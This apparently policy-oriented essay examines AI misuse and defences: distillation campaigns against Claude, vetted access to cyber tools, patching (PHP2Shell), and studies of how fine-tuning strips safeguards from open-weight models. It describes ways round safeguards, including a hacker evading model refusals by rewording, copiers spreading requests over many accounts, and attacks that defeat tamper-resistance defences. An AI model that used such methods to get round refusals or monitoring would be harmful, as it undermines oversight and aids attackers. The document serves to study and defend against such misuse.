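In a February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic accused three companies of copying Claude, attributing over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Together they used about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so its average must have been well over 3,000. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests.

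The campaigns grew after that. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic observed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 from operators it linked to Alibaba. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, this campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account.

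If Anthropic had capped accounts at 100 exchanges a day, the same peak would have needed about 30,000 accounts. At an illustrative $20 a month each, they would have cost $600,000 a month instead of $70,000. A company the size of Alibaba could afford that, so the main benefit may be that 30,000 accounts are much harder to run than 3,500 without leaving a common trace. In the DeepSeek campaign, for example, accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. A provider that recognises such a group can apply one cap to all of it.

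A low cap could also restrict legitimate users. A programmer whose AI agent works all day could plausibly exceed 100 exchanges, so a provider would have to give established or verified customers a higher limit. Copiers will then try to impersonate those customers, which is a problem for tiered access. Anthropic says copiers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups. The company has tightened its checks on all three.

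Other methods avoid per-account limits altogether. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe systems that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Anthropic says some companies bought saved conversations from resellers, while some secretly sent their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers. Because those requests are genuine customer questions, they give little hint that a competitor will train on the replies.

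Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that early evidence suggests new methods have cut the amount of data copiers obtain by around 90 to 99%. Outsiders can't readily check this, but even a 90% cut would matter a lot, because a tenth of the data makes a much worse training set. The same reduction would help less against hacking, where an attacker who fails nine times and succeeds once may have everything they wanted.

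### Defenders without the right credentials

Limiting access to people a provider trusts can leave out many who need it. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, but at the time it had admitted about 200 organisations. Large companies got the first chance to find flaws in their own software, although volunteers who maintain small but widely used programs may need help more.

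The programmes have since opened up considerably. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can now apply for Anthropic's Defense Access with an ordinary paid plan. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. OpenAI had earlier committed $10 million in credits to security teams.

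Offensive testing remains much harder to get into. Only organisations can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, so a freelance penetration tester has to join or start a company. A small testing firm without one of the accepted credentials needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Even an honest person just starting out will struggle to meet these terms.

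Even a quick review of an access request can be too slow in an emergency. Axios reports that the hosting site Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 while investigating a break-in because the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests. Organisations can apply for access in advance, but many won't think to do so until they have an emergency. A provider could reduce this problem by granting brief emergency access to people whose identity it has already checked.

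### The cost in privacy

A provider that checks who its customers are has to collect passports and company records, and one that monitors them has to keep what they write. A security team's messages may describe flaws it hasn't yet repaired. Anyone who broke into the provider's records would find both the flaws and the names of the people working on them.

Supporters can answer that these customers choose to apply and get something in return. That is a reasonable defence of vetted tiers, but it doesn't cover everyone affected, because Anthropic also required 30-day retention for Fable 5, the public version. It admitted that this had real downsides with customers. The US order could push companies further. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they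 need controls to assess users' nationality.

Anthropic is preparing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which may offer a technical compromise. It would run automated checks on prompts and answers stored in the customer's own infrastructure, so the provider could look for abuse without keeping its own copy. Large organisations will probably benefit first, since independent researchers are unlikely to have suitable infrastructure.

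### Who decides

Selective access also gives AI companies power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how these companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. If it did so by mistake, a security firm that has built its work around Mythos could lose much of its business.

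OpenAI shares at least part of this concern. It says it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposes clear criteria that automated systems can apply. This would make favouritism harder. But OpenAI would still write the criteria, and automated checks can reject people without explanation.

The power to limit access is greatest when users can't see it being used. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) criticised a restriction that Anthropic announced on using Fable 5 to work towards competing AI models. Unlike Fable's limits on hacking, which are visible, this one would make the model less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but even a restriction that small weakens the argument that access limits exist only to prevent serious harm, because the same controls can protect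 a company from competition.

Handing the decisions to a government would create a different problem, as the June order suggests. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. It has also suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects such as Glasswing. Such a body could hear appeals from customers who lose access and check whether the vetting treats small applicants fairly. It would need its own money and staff so that the companies it oversees couldn't pressure it by threatening to stop paying.

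## The case for spending on defences outside the model

Limiting access to a dangerous ability works only while the ability is hard to get elsewhere. Supporters of defences outside the model expect rival developers to match any such ability within months, whatever one provider does, and expect some of them to publish the weights. They would rather spend money on protecting what attackers target or exploit, such as software, banks and the companies that make DNA. Fixing a software flaw protects the software's users from every attacker who would have exploited it, whether or not the attacker uses a language model.

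In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (June 2026), the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. They asked organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, tighten logins and permissions, and practise responding to break-ins. They admitted that none of this advice was new and assumed that some attacks would succeed anyway.

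In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) concludes that restricting access to models is futile, which the agencies don't say. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

Uren's main example is a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Researchers at OALABS, who obtained his working files, found that his prompts were often vague and unskilled and Claude supplied much of the technique. He claimed the companies had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got through by rewording the request. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own machine. That seems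 plausible, but the case also supports investing in monitoring, since a thousand sessions should give a provider much more evidence of misuse than a single request.

Nathan Lambert was more doubtful about how fast these abilities spread. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in April 2026, he argued that open-weight models kept up well on key benchmarks but couldn't yet work as reliably as closed ones across a wide range of tasks. He thought the important question was when they would match the specific skills needed for hacking. He still took this risk more seriously than earlier, more hypothetical alarms about open models. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* described an open model, GLM-5.2, that could match the agentic abilities of models like Opus 4.8, so at least part of the advantage Lambert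 saw in closed models was short-lived.

### What a delay is worth

People who expect dangerous abilities to spread can still support holding back a new model for a while. Anthropic expected many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and it started Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. But a restriction like this only gives defenders more time, so its value depends on how they use it.

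Suppose defenders fix a constant share r of the remaining serious flaws each month, and no new ones appear. After a delay of D months, the share still unfixed is:

share left = (1 − r)^D

| Share fixed each month | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 78% |
| 5% | 74% | 54% |
| 20% | 26% | 7% |

If repairs fix 2% of the remaining flaws each month, extending the delay from six months to twelve gives time to fix only about another tenth of the original flaws. At 5% a month, it gives time to fix about another fifth. Paying for faster repairs can therefore make a restriction more useful, although people often present the two as alternatives.

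The calculation overstates what defenders gain, because an attacker may need only one flaw to get into a system. Fixing half the flaws won't necessarily prevent half the break-ins. Restrictions can also slow defenders down. One security researcher told Axios that he studies frontier models to see how abilities such as finding software flaws are developing, and that he worried losing access would leave defenders less able to anticipate attacks.

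### What happened to Glasswing's findings

Project Glasswing began in April 2026, and by May 22 Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed, but it did give figures for a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
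|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to the project's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow because most of the reports were recent, but it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If this average covers only flaws already patched, it will rise as maintainers finish the harder ones.

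Progress was still slow five months into the project, when the security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public ledger and found 202 fixes, or 0.8% of all findings. That figure is unfair to maintainers, because about 90% of the findings had never reached them. They had received 2,298 reports, of which about 9% had a confirmed fix. That would be just under 2% a month if every report had arrived at the start, but many came later, so the true rate must be higher.

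Organisations with paid engineers have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies repairing their own code. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, argues that AI has so far favoured defenders, partly because it helps them deal with bugs in bulk. The Glasswing figures fit this view for companies with enough engineers, but volunteers seem to need help with repairs more than they need longer lists of flaws.

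In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier finds it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objects that Anthropic withholds details and expects people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason not to describe flaws that attackers could still use, but its partners could publish how many they have fixed without helping attackers.

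### PHP2Shell and the speed of patching

Even after developers repair a program, its users aren't safe until they install the new version. In October 2026, PHP2Shell required both steps. It was a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language that about 70% of websites use.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the flaws to 2024, when a developer fixing a different problem noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request used too much of it. Nobody knew how to exploit this, and each proposed fix risked breaking other software or creating new problems, so the work stalled repeatedly. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames it on how its security team made decisions and on a lack of resources.

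The flaw became urgent on August 11, 2026, when a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported that an attacker could use it to run commands on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. On August 24, the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it. Since several teams found the problem within two weeks, hostile groups with similar tools could probably have found it too.

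The foundation's security staff then made the fix their top priority and finished it in ten weeks. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the plan was to give the fix to the largest web hosts before the public release, so that much of the internet would already be safe when attackers learned about the flaws.

News leaked two days before the planned release. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, which kept circulating after the firm deleted it. The foundation also accuses the security company Chainguard of releasing the fix early, which let attackers study it before most users could install it. Chainguard didn't respond to requests for comment. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day, to October 21.

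Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) reports that the British government suspended 32 services, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the fix. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline too. Patching in a hurry therefore disrupted services even at organisations that nobody successfully attacked.

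*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17. Whittaker thinks the early attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them independently. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

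Hardly any PHP2Shell attacks are known to have worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation by October 26. One researcher had recorded 35 successes, but only on decoy servers he had made easy to exploit. Two days later, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) showed 209,276 attempts and two successes, both against the company's own vulnerable decoys.

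This good outcome is only limited evidence that fast patching works. Whittaker partly credits the coordinated release but also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to move much faster. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

Defenders may have much less time when a flaw is easy to exploit. In July 2026, attackers began using a flaw in the popular website builder WordPress about 90 minutes after its developers released a fix, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Only automatic updates are likely to protect many sites that quickly.

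Many servers will stay vulnerable for much longer. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco Talos, a security research group, that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive the fix. Another analysis found at least 758,000 internet addresses running PHP versions that no longer get updates. Even administrators who updated promptly had to update again in November, when PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, including one caused by an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

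The foundation's experience is a fairly good argument for paying maintainers. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. From July to mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The foundation says several people could work on the fix full time only because it could pay them. Extra staff might have solved the problem in 2024, but money alone wouldn't have settled the disagreement over which fix to use.

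### DNA orders and disease surveillance

Someone who gets dangerous biological instructions from a model still has to obtain materials. Many laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. Like software repairs, these checks apply whichever model the buyer used. But a buyer can look for a company that doesn't screen, and comparing orders with known threats may miss a new design. Investment therefore needs to cover both small and large suppliers and keep the screening methods up to date.

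Disease surveillance helps if prevention fails. Hospitals can report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can test sewage for pathogens before many people seek treatment. If cases double every five days, a response that starts 20 days earlier faces one-sixteenth as many cases. The same systems detect natural outbreaks, so the money isn't wasted even if nobody attacks.

In biology, the nearest equivalent to a software patch is a vaccine, which takes much longer to develop and distribute, and people may die in the meantime. This makes it more important to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of models. Biology is also where filtering training data has worked best.

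### Fraud checks

Banks can stop a fraudulent payment without knowing whether AI helped with the scam. They can delay an unusual transfer or call the customer on a number they already have. Anthropic says its model Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. This is a single success that Anthropic chose to report, so it is weak evidence of how often such checks work or how many legitimate payments they delay.

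Online platforms can make scams harder to set up. Uren mentions a plan to require Android apps in Google Play and six other stores to come from verified accounts, starting in September 2026. Such a rule could hinder operations like the fake dating apps that Anthropic found, at least until criminals get hold of verified accounts.

The police can also attack the infrastructure behind cybercrime. In June 2026, an international operation called Endgame took down 106 servers and domains belonging to one criminal network, and Dutch police removed malware from nearly 15,000 WordPress sites. But criminals often rebuild. Endgame disrupted a malware program called Bumblebee in May 2024, but Bumblebee was back by October. Uren compares this work to mowing a lawn. It can still be worthwhile, because rebuilding takes criminals time and effort, but governments have to keep paying for it.

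### Harms that nobody can repair

Defences outside the model can do little about some harms. No software update will stop someone from making sexual images of a child on their own computer. A company can repair the flaw an attacker used to steal its data, but it can't make the data secret again. For these abuses, spending on the models themselves or on the sites that distribute them may do more good.

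Many potential victims also can't use the help on offer. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies tell boards to give their cyber leaders authority and resources, but a small clinic or shop may have no security staff. Funding would probably reach more of these victims through web hosts, software maintainers and banks, which can protect many customers without asking them to do anything.

Terrorism is the hardest case for a strategy that concentrates on protecting the targets of attacks. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments throughout a model's life could contribute to the first major terrorist attack in which AI helps with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons. It also makes nine falsifiable predictions.

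The study puts part of the responsibility on developers and distributors, which Uren expects to fail at keeping dangerous models from bad actors. A terrorist group without much technical skill might still give up if the models it can easily get won't help, even if Uren is right that developers and distributors can't stop everyone. Preventing even one mass-casualty attack would justify a lot of spending.

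## Whether protection in the weights survives further training

An open-weight model will keep refusing harmful requests only if its safeguards still work after someone has tried to remove them. Researchers who invent a defence usually test it against attacks they have chosen themselves. In 2026, several groups ran tougher tests on other researchers' defences, and nearly all of the defences failed.

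### A common test for 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same set of attacks. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence. One of the defences was TAR, which trains a model against simulated attackers.

The researchers used nine kinds of tampering. Two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken refusals by accident. Six were different forms of fine-tuning on harmful data, and one interfered with the model's internal states while it was running. For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most damaging one. This search makes it much less likely that a defence looks strong just because the tester picked poor settings.

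They measured the damage with StrongREJECT, a test in which a separate model reads a harmful request and the answer to it, then scores the answer from 0 to 1. A refusal scores close to 0, and an answer scores near 1 only if it complies with the request and is specific and convincing.

Measuring how harmful a model's answers are is more informative than counting refusals, because a model can comply with a request without saying anything harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared the two kinds of measurement on models fine-tuned with ordinary instructions. The models complied more often than they gave harmful answers, and in one small model compliance rose while harmfulness fell.

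In TamperBench, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after its most damaging attack. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Bigger models don't seem any safer. In a smaller set of experiments, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93.

Hossain and colleagues excluded from these figures any result in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without such a limit, a search for the most harmful answers can pick settings that badly damage the model. When they removed the limit, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18% under one attack. A model that damaged may agree to any request, but its answers probably aren't very useful.

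The limit doesn't count ability that a model lost before the attack, though, which matters for judging TAR. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the best result among the five defended versions. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, so an attacker would do better to start from the undefended model. Roughly 8 points of the gap came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

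The researchers also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. None resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, and harmful fine-tuning still brought the average StrongREJECT score to at least 0.70.

Some defences did work against a deliberately weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. It was much less effective for Llama-3-8B, which still reached 0.41. This attack resembles an honest user's contaminated data more than a serious attempt to remove safeguards, so I expect these defences to be more useful for preventing accidents than for stopping abuse.

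TamperBench tested only defences that make a model refuse, so it has no results for filtered training data.

### Training for longer

A developer must choose a defence before releasing the weights, and the attacker can then train for as long as they like. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined fifteen recent defences. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and others try to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability. All fifteen are designed around a limited version of the attack, such as a short simulation or a small change to the weights. Nothing keeps the protection in place once training goes beyond those limits.

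To test this, the researchers applied six of the defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights and attacked each combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Every attack trained the model on the same 9,000 harmful examples three times, over 3,375 steps. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT and general ability with 600 questions from four standard tests.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The rise averaged 0.372 but ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference after three passes through the data. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

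Other combinations did better. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | General ability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.393 | 45.1% → 53.7% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.521 | 57.4% → 50.1% |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 45.5% → 25.5% |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | 0.069 at most | 42.5% → 37.8% |

The Vaccine run is the worst outcome for a defender, because the attacker got a model that was both more harmful and better at ordinary questions. With VAA on Qwen3, the attacker got a badly damaged model, so the defence at least partly succeeded.

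VAA on Zephyr is the only clear case of a defence that held, and it held at all three learning rates. But the defended model scored 42.5% on general ability at release, compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr, and few developers would accept such a loss. Zloczower and colleagues also can't say whether the defence would survive a longer attack. They ran each attack once, with a single dataset, so individual results could change if the attacks were repeated, though the overall pattern probably wouldn't.

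Some defences built against fine-tuning also fail against tampering that needs no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that such tampering raised attack success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Why outsiders find less resistance

Casper and colleagues note that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best result they find is resistance to several hundred training steps.

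Part of this gap comes from counting in different units. A training step usually processes several examples at once. In the attack by Zloczower and colleagues, each step processed eight, so 3,375 steps covered 27,000 examples. At that rate, a claim of resistance to 4,000 examples means 500 steps, which is about what outsiders find. A claim of 40,000 examples means 5,000 steps, which the outside tests don't support for defences added after pre-training.

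Much of the remaining gap seems to come from the attacker's settings. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on hazardous biology at several learning rates. The table shows how two of these versions then scored on multiple-choice questions about the subject, where guessing would score 25%.

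| Defence | Before the attack | Slowest training | Five times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (ordinary unlearning) | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 62.5% after 40 steps | 63.4% after 30 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 60.9% after 126 steps | 63.8% after 66 steps |

TAR appeared to work very well at the slowest setting, but at five times that speed, the model recovered most of the knowledge in about 126 steps. TAR still lasted two to three times as long as RMU, so training against simulated attackers helped, though far less than it appears from the first column of results.

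Changing the random seed, the training software or the data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original evaluations of TAR and a second defence, RepNoise. Zloczower and colleagues cite this finding from work by Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and others.

This can happen without dishonesty, because people who invent a defence have limited time and little incentive to search for the settings that break it. A funder could fix this fairly cheaply by making part of a grant depend on an outside team's attempt to break the defence.

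### Raising the price

Supporters of tamper resistance can reply that it only has to make an attack take more effort or money than most abusers will spend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers. Even a modest obstacle might therefore stop the less skilled or less motivated users.

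Rosati and colleagues worked out what such an obstacle would involve. Fine-tuning moves the weights in small steps towards values that suit the new task. Under standard assumptions, a basic form of training is sure to have nearly settled once the number of steps, k, reaches:

k = L²d² / ε²

Here d is the distance between the released weights and the weights the attacker needs, and ε sets how close to convergence the training has to get. L measures how quickly the slope of the training error can change as the weights move. When L is large, the attacker has to take smaller steps to avoid overshooting.

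A defender can try to increase d or L. Increasing d is difficult because a trained model is already close to the weights that most new tasks need. Increasing L looks more promising, since doubling it quadruples the number of steps. One method increases L without changing the model's answers and takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b.

Rosati and colleagues also proved that the defence has a serious limit. An attacker who knows enough about it can restore fast training, and the only drawback is that the model grows in proportion to the repair. The same limit applies to a broad class of methods that work by slowing training. The researchers think that slowing training can still help against accidental misuse, but that defences against informed attackers will need to work on some other principle.

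### Simulating stronger attackers

Training a defence against longer attacks can improve it. TAR simulates attacks of 64 steps and starts a new one for every update, so longer attacks would take a great deal of compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) presents PATCHER, a method that needs less compute.

In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful data for 300 steps. The developer records the total change this makes to the weights, δ, and then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimise:

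α · E(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · E(θ)

E is the model's error on a set of safe answers, θ is its current weights, and α is set to one half. The model therefore learns to answer safely both with its current weights and with the attacker's change added to them. Reusing one δ for 1,000 steps saves most of the computation. Fifteen rounds took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when the attack and the defence ran in parallel on separate chips.

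The main tests of PATCHER used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 maths problems, the protected model gave fully harmful answers 18.2%, 18.1% and 26.5% of the time on three sets of harmful requests. Ordinary safety training was the second-best method, with rates of 56.0%, 38.8% and 58.6%, so PATCHER's rates were 53.4% to 67.5% lower. Oddly, the three older defences in the comparison, including TAR, all did worse than having no special defence.

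The improvement depends heavily on which model scores the answers. The main results use one language model as the judge. When four other models scored the answers, PATCHER still came first, but its average advantage over ordinary safety training shrank to between 22% and 27%.

The protection also weakens when the attacker departs from the simulation. More attacks succeeded when the attacker used more training data or certain other training settings, and in one configuration the success rate rose above 60%. On Llama3-8B, even the standard attack succeeded on 56.4% of the first set of requests, compared with 90.7% for ordinary safety training. The researchers suggest simulating a wider variety of attackers, which would probably help but would make the method more expensive.

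### What an attack costs

The importance of a longer attack depends on the price of a training step. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites earlier work in which Lermen and others undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large model, for under $200 of computing.

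Suppose a successful attack on an unprotected model costs $20, and an attacker without a proven method needs as many tries as TamperBench allowed.

| Training needed, compared with no defence | One attempt | 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $20 | $800 |
| 10 times as much | $200 | $8,000 |
| 100 times as much | $2,000 | $80,000 |

A tenfold increase might put off someone who is merely curious. Even a hundredfold increase wouldn't stop a criminal group that expects to earn more than $80,000, let alone a state. The increase would have to be even larger to matter to the kind of attacker OpenAI considered in its tests, who could spend over a million dollars on computing.

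The bigger problem for this argument is that only one person has to pay to remove a model's refusals. If that person posts the altered model, everyone else can download it for free. A price that deters 99% of abusers from removing the refusals themselves may therefore protect nobody for long, unless the other 1% keep the altered model to themselves.

The argument works better for filtered knowledge than for refusals, because an attacker trying to restore the knowledge also has to find suitable training data. Needing that data is a more promising obstacle than needing extra training steps, since computing keeps getting cheaper while secret laboratory data does not.

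### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer who can't rely on safeguards to survive further training can instead test how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues played the part of an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

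They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and its general abilities survived. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some about troubleshooting laboratory work. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which players break into a practice system to find hidden text.

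The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models were about equal on average.

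gpt-oss did worse than o3 on every hacking test, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The extra training barely helped. Most of gpt-oss's failures, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early, had little to do with security.

The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open models, since abusers could already download those. On SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. They concluded that releasing it would add at most slightly to the biological abilities available to the public. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

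This was a much better basis for a decision than counting how often the unmodified model refuses. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

Being no more capable than o3 doesn't make gpt-oss as safe as o3, because OpenAI can monitor and withdraw o3. The comparison with open models is also limited, because the total increase in risk can become very large even if each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

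The tests may also have underestimated what a real attacker could achieve. The training sets were fairly small, the software tools were simple, and nobody tried training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. But the researchers didn't retrain the rival open models, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond what those models could do. They studied only biology and hacking, which leaves out fraud and most other everyday abuse. OpenAI was also testing a model it wanted to release, so a similar test by an outside body would be more convincing.

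The results are also specific to 2025. Results from an open model that failed every unaided network attack are a poor guide to models such as GLM-5.3, whose developer delayed releasing the weights because of the model's hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might eventually reach the High level. They called for new ways to stop people from retraining models for harmful tasks, and for more spending on society's defences against biological and cyber attacks.

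## Whether providers can tell abuse from legitimate use

The provider of a closed model can guard its fine-tuning service and monitor use only as well as it can recognise abuse, which is hard for three reasons. Abuse is rare, so even an accurate check flags more innocent users than abusers. A dual-use request can look identical whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. And an abuser can split a harmful job into many requests that each look harmless.

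### False alarms when abuse is rare

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is abusive. An automatic check catches 95% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It produces 950 true flags and about 50,000 false ones, so under 2% of its flags are right. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = a·c / [a·c + (1 − a)·f]

Here a is the share of conversations that are abusive, c is the share of abusive conversations that the check catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. When a is much smaller than f, catching more abuse hardly changes the result. Catching every abusive conversation would add 50 true flags, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 25,000 false ones.

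If a second check rereads the flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, 855 true flags and about 500 false ones remain, so 63% of those flags are correct. The result depends heavily on how common abuse is, which no provider knows exactly.

| Abusive conversations | Flags that are right after one check | After two checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% | 94% |
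| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 15% |

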